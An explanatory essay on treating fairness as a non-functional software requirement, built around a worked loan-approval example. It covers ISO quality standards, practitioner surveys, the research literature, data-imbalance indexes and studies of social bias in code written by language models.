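# Fairness as a non-functional requirement of software

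## Non-functional requirements and software that decides about people

In software engineering, a system is fair if it does not treat some people systematically worse than others because of characteristics such as sex, race or age. Fairness matters most for data-driven software, which takes part of its behaviour from patterns in past records instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. Banks use such software to decide on loans, employers to sort job applications, and hospitals to help with diagnoses. Many engineers class fairness as a non-functional requirement, alongside security, reliability and usability. *Software Fairness Debt* (de Souza Santos, Freire and colleagues, 2024) does the same, and also calls it a quality attribute, the usual name for a property by which people judge software. InformIT's *Understanding Quality Attributes in Software Architecture*, a textbook chapter on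 software design, says a quality attribute must be "measurable or testable". Much of the argument is about whether fairness can meet that condition.

### What a system does and how well it does it

Functional requirements define what a system must do, and non-functional requirements define how well it must do it, or within what limits. *Machine Learning in Production* (Kästner, 2025) gives the example of a smartwatch that detects falls. The requirement to call emergency services after a fall is functional, while the requirement that the fall detector respond in under 100 milliseconds is non-functional. A watch that called for help an hour late would still meet the functional requirement as written.

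The line between functional and non-functional requirements is not always clear. Glinz, in *On Non-Functional Requirements*, surveyed existing definitions, found no consensus, and used a security example to show one problem, which is that the classification can depend on how a requirement is written. A ban on unauthorised access to customer data is non-functional, and so is a requirement that an unauthorised person's chance of reaching the data be below one in 100,000. But a rule that the database opens only to users with an authorised name and password is functional, although it addresses the same concern. Eckhardt, Vogelsang and Méndez Fernández (2016), in *Are "Non-functional" Requirements really Non-functional?*, classified 530 non-functional requirements from 11 industrial specifications and concluded that most of them describe what the system does.

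Fairness, too, can be stated as a rule about behaviour or as a quality. "The software shall not read the applicant's sex" is a rule about behaviour, and a programmer can confirm it by reading the code. "Approval rates for men and women shall differ by no more than five percentage points" is a quality, and someone has to measure the rates to check it. A system can satisfy either requirement and violate the other.

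Eckhardt and colleagues note that teams usually write non-functional requirements vaguely and without quantitative measures, which makes them hard to test. For example, "The system shall be fast" doesn't define how fast. To make this requirement usable, a team needs a measure, a threshold and a way to check whether the system meets it.

For response time, the measure might be the time within which the system answers 90 percent of requests, and the threshold might be two seconds. Without a threshold, nobody can tell whether the measured time is good enough. For the check, Kästner asks a team to write down what data it will collect and how it will compute the result. For example, the team could log the time of every request and every answer, take the fastest 90 percent from the last 24 hours, and report the slowest of those. Kästner's rule of thumb is to imagine a dispute before a judge, in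 which an independent party has to repeat the measurement from the description alone.

Engineers already agree to measure speed in units of time. Glinz points out that other qualities have no generally accepted measures, so stakeholders must first agree on how to measure them. This is awkward for fairness, because some stakeholders stand to gain or lose from the choice of measure.

### How data-driven software gets made

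In ordinary software, a programmer can specify what each function should return and then test whether it does. A bank cannot write such a specification for whether a person will repay a loan, so it uses machine learning, in which an algorithm builds a model from past cases. The model then predicts from an application whether the applicant will repay. According to Kästner, engineers testing such a component ask whether it works well enough on average, rather than whether it is correct.

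*The Gold in Bias* (2026) begins its list of development stages with data collection, while *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) begins a step earlier, with problem formulation, the translation of business needs into technical choices. The earlier start seems right for a question about fairness, since much happens before anyone works with data.

At the requirements stage, the bank has to turn "lend profitably" into something a model can predict. It might choose "repays in full" or "never falls three months behind". A borrower who loses a job, misses four payments and then clears the debt is a success under the first definition but a failure under the second. In an annex to its guidance on AI, the UK's data protection regulator lists this choice of target as one that may affect fairness (ICO, 2023). Most research has focused on other stages. Of the 95 studies in *A Systematic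 Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025), 6 dealt with problem definition, compared with 31 on model development and 34 on monitoring.

Next, the bank gathers its old loans, each labeled with whether the borrower repaid. These records cover only people the bank chose to lend to. The team then chooses which fields, or features, the model will use, such as income, existing debts, payment history and perhaps the address. In training, the algorithm adjusts the model until its predictions fit the old records as closely as possible. The model usually produces a score, and the team sets a cut-off above which the bank approves the loan.

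Testing means running the model on records that the team kept out of training and counting how often it gets the answer right. Practitioners think of accuracy well before fairness. *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues, 2026) reports a small survey in which 22 practitioners gave 128 answers about which properties they test, or should test. Accuracy made up about 19 percent of the answers and bias about 6 percent, and the word fairness came up twice.

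*From Models to Systems*, a chapter of Kästner's book, stresses that a model is usually one component among many in a larger system. At the bank, the released model might work alongside a web form, an identity check, a program that writes the refusal letters, and a loan officer who may or may not have the power to overrule the score. After release, the team monitors whether the model still performs well as applicants and the economy change. This monitoring misses wrongful refusals, because the bank can see which borrowers default but not which refused applicants would have repaid.

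### Protected attributes and proxies

A protected attribute is a personal characteristic that should not normally decide how someone is treated. ICO's *What about fairness, bias and discrimination?* mentions gender, race, age, health, religion, disability and sexual orientation. US federal law adds others, including pregnancy, veteran status and genetic information. There are exceptions. *Fairness*, another chapter of Kästner's book, notes that a US lender that considers a person's sex in a mortgage decision breaks the law, but a doctor who ignores it in a diagnosis may miss something, because some conditions are far more common in one sex.

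Deleting the protected field before training is rarely enough to make a system fair, because other fields can carry much of the same information. An unprotected field that correlates closely with a protected attribute is called a proxy. In a country with segregated neighbourhoods, for example, an address is a reasonable guide to race. *Fairness* gives less obvious cases, such as "cheerleading" or "sailing team" in a list of activities, from which a model can estimate gender or social class. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the training algorithm uses whatever helps it fit the old records, and if those records differ by race, an address helps. *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements* (2025) likewise warns that avoiding protected characteristics does not by itself prevent discrimination.

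A team can't simply delete the proxies as well, because some of them are also the best evidence a lender has. *Fairness* cites Federal Reserve figures for 2019 showing that white families in the US held on average 7.8 times the wealth of Black families and earned 70 percent more. Income and wealth therefore correlate with race, but they also bear directly on whether someone can repay a mortgage. A bank that removed every such field would have little information left for judging applicants.

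### A bank, two groups and 2,000 applicants

Suppose a bank builds a loan-approval model and receives 2,000 applications, 1,000 from group A and 1,000 from group B. In group A, 800 applicants would repay a loan. In group B, 600 would. The example assumes these numbers are known, although a real bank cannot know them in advance and never finds out whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid.

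A "positive" is a prediction that the applicant will repay, which leads to an approval. A true positive is an applicant whom the bank approves and who repays. A false positive is an applicant whom the bank approves and who defaults. A false negative is an applicant whom the bank refuses but who would have repaid. A true negative is an applicant whom the bank refuses and who would have defaulted. The two kinds of mistake harm different people. A false positive costs the bank money and may leave the borrower in trouble, whereas a false negative denies an applicant the loan for a home or a business.

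Say the model produces these results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay (true positives) | 720 | 450 |
| Approved, would default (false positives) | 80 | 50 |
| Refused, would have repaid (false negatives) | 80 | 150 |
| Refused, would have defaulted (true negatives) | 120 | 350 |

The bank's testers submit a complete application and get a decision. When they leave out the income, they get an error message. A score above the cut-off produces an approval, a score below it produces a refusal letter, and the same application submitted twice gets the same answer. Every functional test passes. The model also meets the bank's requirement of at least 80 percent accuracy, since it is correct for 1,640 of the 2,000 applicants, or 82 percent. The risk department is satisfied too, because one in ten approved borrowers defaults in both group A and group B.

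Among applicants who would have repaid, however, the bank turns away 80 of 800 in group A (one in ten) and 150 of 600 in group B (one in four).

The model approves 300 fewer people in group B than in group A, partly because fewer people in B would repay. A model that made no mistakes would approve 800 people in A and 600 in B, a gap of 200. The other 100 come from the model's mistakes. In group A, 80 wrongful approvals offset 80 wrongful refusals, but in group B wrongful refusals outnumber wrongful approvals by 100. Whether the gap of 200 is acceptable depends on why fewer people in B would repay, which the table doesn't show.

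None of the 150 refusals looks like a bug, because everyone involved knows that the model makes mistakes and no specification says that a particular applicant in group B must get a loan. The problem appears only when someone compares the mistakes across groups. Brun and Meliou (2018), in *Software Fairness*, identify this as a difference from ordinary correctness, which a single bad run can disprove, whereas a fairness property often summarises many runs. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) defines a fairness bug as an imperfection that causes a gap between the actual and the required fairness conditions. This bank has not required any fairness conditions, so by that definition its testers have no fairness bug to report.

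A fairness requirement could have specified either group or individual fairness. Definitions of group fairness compare a rate, such as approvals or errors, between groups. Definitions of individual fairness require similar decisions for people who are alike in the respects relevant to the decision. Whether the bank satisfies group fairness depends on the rate chosen. Approved borrowers default at the same rate in groups A and B, but the rate at which the bank refuses people who would have repaid differs between the groups.

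People who agree that this bank has a problem can disagree about what kind it is. Brun and Meliou see fairness as a software quality, which engineers should specify, design for, test and maintain as they do security. Much machine-learning research locates the problem in the data and the model, for instance in old records with too few borrowers from group B, and tries to fix it there. de Souza Santos and colleagues also consider the practices and teams that produce the software. For them, a source of imbalance (anything in development that makes results systematically worse for some people) can be a developer's unexamined assumption as easily as a skewed dataset. A fourth view is that software alone cannot be fair or unfair. *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements* quotes an earlier statement of this view, that "fairness is a property of the software composed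 into its system". For the bank, that system includes the loan officer who can overrule a score and any process for appealing a refusal.

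## The view that fairness is a software quality like security

Brun and Meliou wrote their six-page 2018 paper as a call to action for software engineering researchers, and it reports no experiment. Machine-learning researchers were already building models designed to stay fair even when trained on biased data, and a new conference on the subject had drawn machine-learning, policy and legal experts but few software engineers. Brun and Meliou thought the new models could be only part of the solution, because bias has causes that better learning methods do not address.

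### Causes of bias besides data

They name ambiguous or incomplete requirements, poor design, coding errors, and unintended interactions between components. The bank's loan system could have any of these problems.

Its requirements are already incomplete, since they set no fairness conditions. A poor design decision might be to accept only payslips from a single employer as proof of income, which shuts out people with two part-time jobs. A coding error might be to convert weekly pay to annual pay by multiplying by 48 instead of 52. People paid weekly would then appear to earn about 8 percent less than they do, while people paid monthly would be unaffected. A harmful interaction might occur if the identity check returns a blank when it cannot match a hyphenated surname, and the scoring program treats a blank as "no credit history", even though each component does what its programmer intended.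 If part-time jobs, weekly pay or hyphenated surnames are more common in group B, that group is disadvantaged, and cleaning up the old loan records would not fix any of these problems.

Those examples are invented, and real ones are harder to find in the paper. The best-known is a test in which Google Translate turned "He is a nurse. She is a doctor." into Turkish, which has no gendered pronouns, and then back into English with the genders swapped. That bias most likely came from the text the system learned from. Brun and Meliou give no documented case of bias caused by coding errors, and for interactions between components they cite general work on distributed systems that is unrelated to discrimination. The causes are plausible, since software has all sorts of bugs and some will affect one group more than others, but the paper doesn't show how often this happens.

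Brun and Meliou's most useful case is E-Verify, a US government system that employers use to check whether new staff are allowed to work. It relied on records from the Social Security Administration and the Department of Homeland Security, and errors were more common in the Homeland Security records. As a result, E-Verify rejected naturalised citizens at 30 times the rate of natural-born citizens, and legal nonimmigrants at 50 times the rate. Brun and Meliou rightly class this as a data problem, but the errors were in records that the system looked up, so a fairer learning algorithm would not have helped.

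### Four tasks, from requirements to maintenance

If bias can enter at any stage of development, engineers have to work on fairness throughout. Brun and Meliou divide this work into four tasks: eliciting and specifying fairness requirements, designing the system around them, verifying that the finished product meets them, and maintaining fairness as the software changes. Before choosing a model, the bank would ask which applicants the system could hurt and how large a gap between groups to tolerate.

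Much of what engineers would need for this did not exist in 2018. Brun and Meliou asked for a catalogue of fairness definitions with guidance on when to use each, because many of the definitions conflict. They also wanted design patterns for fairness. A design pattern is a reusable solution to a recurring problem, and engineers have many for other qualities. For example, they can avoid a single point of failure by connecting machines as equal peers instead of routing everything through one server. They had no similar set of solutions for fairness problems such as unequal loan refusals.

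The paper's most practical idea concerns maintenance. In ordinary software, a regression is a change that breaks something that used to work, and engineers guard against it by rerunning old tests after every change. Brun and Meliou similarly define a "discrimination regression" as a change to code or data that introduces discrimination.

Suppose the bank finds extra information that helps its model recognise good borrowers in group B. Wrongful refusals in that group fall from 150 to 72 out of 600 (12 percent), while group A's rate stays at 10 percent. The bank now requires the two rates to stay within five percentage points of each other. Six months later, a programmer introduces the weekly-pay error. Wrongful refusals rise to 88 out of 800 in group A (11 percent) and 102 out of 600 in group B (17 percent). If nothing else changes, overall accuracy falls from about 86 percent to 84 percent,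 so the model still passes the accuracy test, which requires at least 80 percent. But the gap between the groups has grown from two points to six, so a fairness test that runs after every change would catch the error.

Including data in the definition matters because retraining the model on last year's loans can change the bank's decisions without anyone editing a line of code. The fairness test therefore has to run after each retraining too. The definition leaves out changes in who applies. If a factory closes and a different mix of people starts applying, the gap can widen although the bank has changed neither code nor data, and tests run only after those changes would miss it.

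### How far the comparison with security holds

Brun and Meliou compare fairness with software quality in general and with security in particular. The strongest similarity is that these qualities depend on many parts of a system. A bank cannot put all its security in one module, because an attacker can get in through the web form, the database or a careless employee. Likewise, the invented faults above are in the income rules, the pay conversion and the link between two components, so an engineer who examined only the model would find none of them.

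Both qualities can also conflict with other things the bank wants. Security measures, for example, tend to make systems harder to use. Fairness measures can even conflict with each other. Brun and Meliou cite an experiment on one dataset in which a constraint against gender discrimination made the model discriminate significantly more by race.

Brun and Meliou argue for starting early because teams that ignore security or maintainability until after they have built a system rarely achieve it, and they expect the same of fairness. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* lists what late repairs can involve, including redesigned user flows, retrained models and sweeping changes to how an organisation manages its data. Neither paper gives cost figures. Late repair seems hard in some cases and easy in others. If the bank never recorded which group its applicants belonged to, it cannot go back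 and compute last year's refusal rates. But the cut-off score is a single number that anyone with access can change in a minute. Separate cut-offs for men and women would be almost as quick to add, although a US mortgage lender that used them would be breaking the law.

The comparison with security is weaker on what counts as a failure. The bank can decide who may read a customer's file, and if anyone else reads it, that is a breach. People argue about how much to spend on security, but they seldom dispute that a breach is a failure. In the case of fairness, people can agree on every number in the table and still disagree about whether the system has failed. The bank can point out that one in ten approved borrowers defaults in each group, so an approval means the same thing in both. A refused applicant in group B can answer that good borrowers in that group are two and a half times as likely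 to be turned away as good borrowers in the other group.

Unfairness also differs from a security breach in who gets hurt and whether the bank notices. The person using the loan software may be a loan officer, while the person it harms is an applicant who never sees the score. Security breaches hurt outsiders too, such as people whose records leak from a company they have never dealt with, but a breach usually also costs the company money in repairs, fines or lost customers. When the bank wrongly refuses a good borrower, the applicant can't buy the house, and the bank loses interest it never knew it could have earned. De Souza Santos and colleagues base their idea of fairness debt on harms of this sort, which fall largely on society. A bank therefore has less self-interest in funding fairness than security, unless a regulator or court gives it a reason.

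Security is a good model for organising fairness work. As with security, teams can start early, check every component and rerun the tests after each change. The comparison is much less useful for deciding what those tests should measure.

### Whether fairness is really "non-functional"

Some would object to the word "non-functional" because it makes fairness sound like a vague aspiration, when much of it consists of ordinary features that somebody has to build. Suppose the bank sets a goal that applicants should be able to get a wrongful refusal corrected. This requires a refusal letter that gives reasons, a page for requesting a review, a queue that sends the request to a loan officer, and a way for the officer to reverse the decision. Each of these is a function that a tester can check like any other.

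There is good evidence for the objection that "non-functional" is a misnomer for fairness, but it applies to security too. Eckhardt and colleagues found that most "non-functional" requirements describe what a system does, and security goals also turn into functions, such as login screens. The objection therefore doesn't undermine the comparison between fairness and security.

Some version of the distinction is still worth keeping, because the goal can go unmet even when every function works. Suppose the bank builds its appeal route and loan officers correct every wrongful refusal that reaches them. Half of the wrongly refused applicants in group A appeal, but only a fifth of those in group B do, perhaps because fewer of them have the time or expect to win. That leaves 40 of the 80 wrongful refusals in group A, or 5 percent of its good borrowers, and 120 of the 150 in group B, or 20 percent.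 The gap between the groups is still 15 percentage points, as it was before the bank built the appeal route, and a good borrower in group B is now four times as likely as one in group A to end up without a loan. A team therefore needs both the functions and a measure of the overall result, and which of them it calls non-functional matters less.

### What the quality standards name

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, jointly publish the main standards that list software qualities. If fairness were an established quality, one would expect to find it there. Their general standard for product quality, ISO/IEC 25010:2023, includes security but not fairness among its nine characteristics, which are functional suitability, performance efficiency, compatibility, interaction capability, reliability, security, maintainability, flexibility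 and safety (ISO, 2023).

The 2023 edition did add "inclusivity" under interaction capability. In the final draft, ISO (2023) defined this as a product's capability to be used by people of various backgrounds, including different ages, ethnicities, genders and economic situations. Inclusivity is about people operating the product, so it differs from fairness even though the two sound similar. The bank could offer its application form in twelve languages, make it work for blind applicants, and still refuse one in four good borrowers in group B.

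ISO/IEC 25059 adapts the general standard to AI systems. Its first edition came out in June 2023, and the European standards body CEN adopted it unchanged in August 2024. The contents list in ISO (2024), the European edition, has headings for robustness and transparency but none for fairness. The nearest heading is "societal and ethical risk mitigation", which ISO (2022), a draft of the first edition, defines as the degree to which an AI system mitigates potential risk to society. A note to that definition includes fairness in a long list with accountability, privacy and labour practices, but does not define it or give a measure for it.

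CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025), the draft second edition, adds environmental sustainability and a set of qualities for AI services, but again has no heading for fairness. Its introduction describes trustworthiness partly as a set of non-functional requirements, so the drafters share that part of the view. Voting on the draft closed on 12 March 2026. ISO lists the revision as still under development, and CEN gives July 2027 as the publication date, so the 2023 edition remains current.

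Bias features more prominently in specialised documents. ISO/IEC TS 12791 (2024) covers the treatment of unwanted bias in machine-learning tasks, and IEEE 7003-2024 covers algorithmic bias. A team has to know it has a bias problem before it looks for either document. The general lists are meant to help earlier, since one stated purpose of ISO/IEC 25059 is to let a team check whether its quality requirements are complete. A bank working through the headings would find robustness listed by name, but would consider fairness only if someone thought of it under societal risk.

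It is not clear why the committees left fairness out. One reason may be that ISO asks teams to measure quality characteristics with validated or widely accepted measures whenever possible, and fairness has no single accepted measure. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the same standard includes "user engagement", which is hardly easier to measure.

### How practitioners rank fairness

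Many of the people who build these systems also give fairness low priority. In May and June 2023, 117 practitioners completed an online survey comparing fairness with six other qualities: accuracy, security and safety (as one item), reliability, performance, usability, and maintainability. For the fields of application they knew best, they judged separately whether each quality was more relevant than fairness, equally relevant or less relevant, on a five-point scale. The results below are the most common answers.

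| Field | Practitioners | Relevance of fairness compared with the other six qualities |
|---|---|---|
| Technical, such as computer vision and transport | 65 | Lower in almost every comparison |
| Socio-cultural, such as education and social media | 21 | Slightly lower overall, but equal in seven comparisons |
| Economic, legal and political | 17 | Mostly lower in economics and finance; above usability and performance in politics and law; also above accuracy and maintainability in law |
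| Medical and scientific | 14 | Lower in almost every comparison, and much lower than most qualities in medicine |

Law is the clear exception to the general pattern. Finance, the bank's own field, follows the pattern, but that finding is based on 17 people at most. The result for medicine is based on even fewer, and it is surprising given how much harm an unfair diagnosis could do.

The organisers excluded anyone who had not worked on a machine-learning project where fairness mattered, so developers in general might well rank it lower still. More than three quarters of the respondents said fairness was worth dealing with at every stage of development. They seem to see it as worth some effort, but secondary when it competes with accuracy or security. It is also unclear whose priorities they were reporting, because they were asked what "is considered" more relevant in a sector. A developer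 who cares about fairness but works for a firm that doesn't could answer either way.

There is little later evidence. In the small survey by Lewis and colleagues, accuracy came up far more often than bias, which is consistent with the earlier result. *Fairness-aware practices from developers' perspective* (Voria, Sellitto and colleagues, 2025) surveyed developers about practices such as balancing data and testing for fairness, rather than how fairness ranks. Neither survey repeats the comparison with six qualities.

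### Where the research has gone

Brun and Meliou wanted researchers to cover the whole life of a system. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* gives some idea of whether they have. It assigns each of 95 studies, found through searches in 2024 and 2025, to one or more stages of software development.

| Stage | Studies out of 95 |
|---|---|
| Planning | 7 |
| Design | 24 |
| Implementation | 46 |
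| Testing | 38 |
| Deployment | 7 |
| Maintenance | 9 |

Testing has had plenty of attention, as Brun and Meliou hoped, but there has been little on planning, when a team would write its fairness requirements, or on maintenance, when it would guard against discrimination regressions.

The count of 9 studies on maintenance is probably the better guide to how much work there is on keeping a live system fair, even though the mapping counts 34 on monitoring when it sorts the same papers by stage of machine-learning development. Many of those 34 are about generating fairness tests, which a team could just as well run before release. The count of 45 studies on "post-processing" also needs careful reading. In machine learning, that term usually means adjusting a model's outputs, but the mapping uses it for anything done after training, including tests.

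Little of this work has come out of industry. In 82 of the 95 studies, every author was an academic, and the other 13 were collaborations between academics and companies. Only 11 studies presented technology at the top two levels of a nine-point scale of technical readiness, meaning that it was complete or proven in real use. The studies also tested on a narrow range of data. About half (48) used one dataset of US census incomes, and 37 used a set of German credit records.

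These counts depend on how the search was done. It covered one database and included only papers of at least eight pages with both "software" and "fairness" in the title, abstract or keywords. It would miss the large amount of machine-learning research on fairness that never uses the word "software", as well as the 2018 paper by Brun and Meliou, which is six pages long.

Even so, the mapping shows which causes of bias this part of the field has studied. It classes 64 studies as dealing with bias in the model, 34 with bias in the data, and only 13 with what it calls user bias, which comes from the decisions and assumptions of the people who gather requirements and design the software. While 75 studies try to find bias and 56 try to reduce it, only 21 try to explain where it came from.

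## The view that unfairness comes mainly from data and models

*Training data debugging for the fairness of machine learning software* (2022) identifies biased features in the training data as the root cause of unfairness in machine-learning software. Even if careful, well-meaning developers write clean code, their system will still disadvantage some people if it learns from records that describe an unequal society. A model also spreads the problem further than a person could. A prejudiced loan officer affects only the applicants at one branch, while a model used across the bank repeats the same mistake at every branch.

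### Faults in the records

The outcome in each old record counts as the correct answer during training. Suppose the bank trained its model to predict its loan officers' past decisions. If those officers had turned away good borrowers in group B, the refusals would count as correct, and a model that copied them would look accurate.

Amazon had a similar problem with software for rating job applicants. As Vetrò, Torchiano and Mecati recount in *A data quality approach to the identification of discrimination risk* (2021), the company began the project in 2014 and used word patterns in ten years of CVs to predict who would make a successful employee. Most of the training data came from men, and the software systematically marked women down. Amazon stopped the project in 2017.

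The bank would do better to predict repayment, which doesn't depend on an officer's opinion. But even a target that looks objective can be a bad choice. Many US hospitals used an algorithm to identify patients who needed extra medical care, and a 2019 study found that it was racially biased. The algorithm used the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for need. According to *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements*, this led the algorithm to underestimate how ill Black patients were compared with equally sick white patients.

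Suppose two people have equally severe diabetes. One sees a specialist every month and costs $10,000 a year, while the other struggles to get appointments and costs $6,000. A model that predicted both costs perfectly would still rank the first patient as needier, so neither improving its accuracy nor collecting more records of Black patients would help. Vetrò and colleagues list this case as an example of data imbalance, meaning unequal numbers of records, but the same fault could appear in a dataset with equal numbers of Black and white patients.

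Sometimes the target is fine but the records are wrong. In Brun and Meliou's E-Verify case, database errors led the system to reject naturalised citizens far more often than natural-born ones. A worker with valid papers can object to such a rejection, but similar errors in training data are even harder to notice. If a branch in a group B neighbourhood records payments a week late, punctual borrowers there look like late payers, and the model learns to predict late payment for people like them. The records set aside for testing contain the same errors, so these predictions look correct when the team tests the model.

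Unfairness can also come from proxies. In 2016, Amazon's software left some largely Black neighbourhoods out of same-day delivery, although it did not explicitly use customers' ethnicity. Words, like addresses, can act as proxies. Vetrò and colleagues cite an experiment in which three machine-learning techniques predicted people's occupations from almost 400,000 online biographies. The techniques' success varied with the existing gender balance of each occupation, even without explicit signs of gender in the text.

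### Too few records from one group

Training usually aims for the fewest mistakes overall, which can work out badly for a small group. The loan example shows how.

Say the bank trained its model on 10,000 old loans, 9,000 to group A and 1,000 to group B. One of the fields is time in the current job. In group A, people who have just changed jobs often default. In group B, many people work on short contracts, so a recent change of job is normal and most of them repay. These are the old records of borrowers who had been in their jobs for less than a year:

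| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid | 270 | 100 |
| Defaulted | 540 | 25 |

The model's inputs don't include group membership. If no other field separates these borrowers, the model has to treat all 935 alike. Refusing them all would be a mistake in 370 cases and approving them all in 565, so the model learns to refuse. That decision is wrong for a third of these borrowers in group A and 80 percent of them in group B.

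If the proportions stay the same among the 2,000 new applicants, 90 people in group A and 125 in group B have recently changed jobs. Under the rule, the bank refuses all of them, including 30 good borrowers in group A and 100 in group B. The rule accounts for two thirds of the 150 wrongful refusals in group B. Without it, the bank would turn away 50 good borrowers in each group, or about 6 percent of good borrowers in A and 8 percent in B, instead of 10 and 25 percent.

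With 9,000 old loans from each group, refusing everyone with a new job would cause 1,170 mistakes and approving them would cause 765, so the model would learn to approve them instead. The only difference is how many people from group B are in the records. This rule is better for group B, but among the new applicants, the bank would also approve 85 more people who default, 60 of them in group A. It could avoid most of those defaults by giving the model each applicant's group and letting it learn separate rules, but using a protected attribute to decide on loans may be illegal.

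This is probably the best argument for blaming data and training. Nobody at the bank wrote a rule about job changes or wanted to harm group B, and an engineer who read all the code would find nothing wrong.

Still, a shortage of records doesn't explain every case of unfairness. COMPAS is software that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In the dataset that Vetrò and colleagues examined, about 51 percent of the records concerned Black defendants and 34 percent white defendants. Yet among defendants who were not rearrested, COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Vetrò and colleagues attribute this disparity to the larger number of records on Black defendants. If too few records can harm a group in one system and too many can harm it in another, a team can't use record counts alone to identify which groups are at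 risk.

### Preparing the data

Before training a model, a team cleans and rearranges its records. This step, called preprocessing, can change which people the model learns about, even though it looks routine.

For instance, many teams delete incomplete records. Suppose 5 percent of the bank's old loans to group A lack an employment history, compared with 30 percent of those to group B, because short contracts are harder to document. Deleting them leaves 8,550 records from group A and 700 from group B. Group B's share falls from 10 percent to under 8, and the deleted borrowers are mostly the contract workers whom the model already misjudges. The team could keep the records and fill the gaps with typical values, but a far larger share of group B than of group A would have an invented job history.

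Preprocessing can also reduce unfairness. *Training data debugging* proposes a method that uses linear regression, which estimates how one quantity varies with another, to find biased features and the biased part of each. It then removes only that part. For income, for example, the method would estimate how much of the variation is associated with group membership and remove it. In tests on nine datasets with three kinds of model, the method improved fairness more than four alternatives did, with similar or less damage to performance.

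It is debatable whether the removed part should be called bias. If people in group B earn less because employers discriminate against them, the difference in income is unjust but also real, and borrowers still have to make their monthly payments out of their actual wages. Regression can measure the difference between the groups, but the bank has to decide whether to ignore it.

### Counting records as an early warning

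If data imbalance causes unfairness, a team might be able to spot the risk before training a model. Vetrò and colleagues tested four indexes that measure how evenly a dataset's records are divided among groups. Each index runs from 0, when every record comes from one group, to 1, when all groups are the same size.

The simplest index is the imbalance ratio, the size of the smallest group divided by the size of the largest. For the bank's old loans, that is 1,000 divided by 9,000, or 0.11. The Gini index uses each group's share of the records. With two groups, it is 2 × (1 − 0.9² − 0.1²), or 0.36. The Simpson index, which uses the same squared shares in a different formula, gives 0.22, and the Shannon index, which uses logarithms, gives 0.47. The Turin researchers treated a value below 0.33 as a sign of higher risk. By that standard, only the imbalance ratio and the Simpson index indicate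 higher risk for the bank's data.

They then calculated the indexes for 30 protected attributes, such as sex and age, across six datasets on credit, justice, income and education. For each attribute, they compared the indexes with the gaps between groups in the resulting predictions. The table shows the correlations. A value of −1 would mean that the gap always shrinks as the data become more balanced, and a value near 0 means no consistent relationship.

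| Index | Gap in positive predictions (for a bank, approvals) | Gap in true-positive rates | Gap in false-positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imbalance ratio | −0.51 | −0.67 | −0.29 |
| Simpson | −0.44 | −0.60 | −0.18 |
| Shannon | −0.35 | −0.58 | −0.09 |
| Gini | −0.28 | −0.47 | 0.01 |

So the indexes are somewhat useful for predicting that a model will overlook good borrowers in one group, but of very little use for predicting false positives. They also fail in some cases. For age in the COMPAS data, all four indexes were above 0.33, but the gaps between age groups were more than 20 percentage points on every measure. For sex in a dataset on young offenders in Catalonia, the imbalance ratio was a worrying 0.14, but the gap in positive predictions was only 2 percentage points. The imbalance ratio also drops to zero whenever one category is empty, even if the records are spread evenly among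 the others.

Chance may explain part of the correlation. One of the largest gaps, 37 percentage points in positive predictions, was between foreign workers and others in a set of 1,000 German credit records. The smaller group made up about 4 percent of the data and the test used 300 records, so that group's rate is based on roughly a dozen people. Groups that small can show large gaps by chance, which would make imbalanced data look unfair even if the model treated everyone alike.

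A year later, Mecati, Adrignola and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Imbalance Thresholds in Input Data*, ran a more controlled test by deliberately changing the balance within the same datasets instead of comparing different attributes. For attributes with two groups, they made 3,600 altered datasets, ranging from extreme imbalance to equal numbers, and trained four kinds of model on each. More balance again went with smaller gaps in true-positive rates, with correlations between −0.34 and −0.40. For the gap in approval rates, the correlation was practically zero. This would be expected if the approval gap comes mainly from differences in the groups' repayment rates, because copying records from group B makes the group larger without changing its repayment rate. For attributes with more than two groups, all the correlations were weak, and in some cases more balance went with larger gaps.

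Mecati and colleagues also looked for a cut-off for each index, below which a team should expect an unfair model. With two groups, the warnings were right about 85 percent of the time and caught about 75 percent of the unfair models, but the indexes also flagged about 70 percent of the fair ones. These averages imply that around 84 percent of all the models counted as unfair, partly because the researchers allowed only small gaps. Flagging every model would therefore have been right about as often as using the indexes.

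Counting records is easy and can give a bank useful information, such as that only 1,000 of its 10,000 loans went to group B. But the results don't justify skipping a comparison of the model's actual decisions, and they are evidence against data imbalance as the main explanation for unfairness.

### Language models as decision-makers and programmers

A bank can also buy a model that somebody else trained. For example, it might use a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, to summarise applicants' letters for a loan officer. The bank then can't count the training records, because it doesn't have them. Language models can favour some groups in such tasks. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research in which language models preferred white, male and younger candidates for senior roles.

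Language models now write a lot of software too, and their biases can pass into it. The earliest results come from models that are now obsolete. In *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Rabbi, Ling and colleagues tested four models from around 2024 on 343 tasks, such as writing a function that decides whether a person is suited to journalism. They ran each program on imaginary people who were identical except for one characteristic, and called it biased if the answers differed. The share of biased programs ranged from 28 percent for CodeLlama to 61 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo. These figures include programs that treated people differently by education or employment status, which an employer may have a good reason to consider. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rates were about 21 percent for gender and about 19 percent for race.

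Chen, Tang and Storer (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models*, studied a case closer to the bank's. They asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to write functions that judge credit risk. They ran the functions on 1,000 German credit records, then switched the sex listed in each record and ran them again. They called a function biased if more than 10 percent of its decisions changed. Of the functions, 62 percent were biased when the prompt told the model to use all nine available fields, including sex, compared with 21 percent when the model could choose which fields to use.

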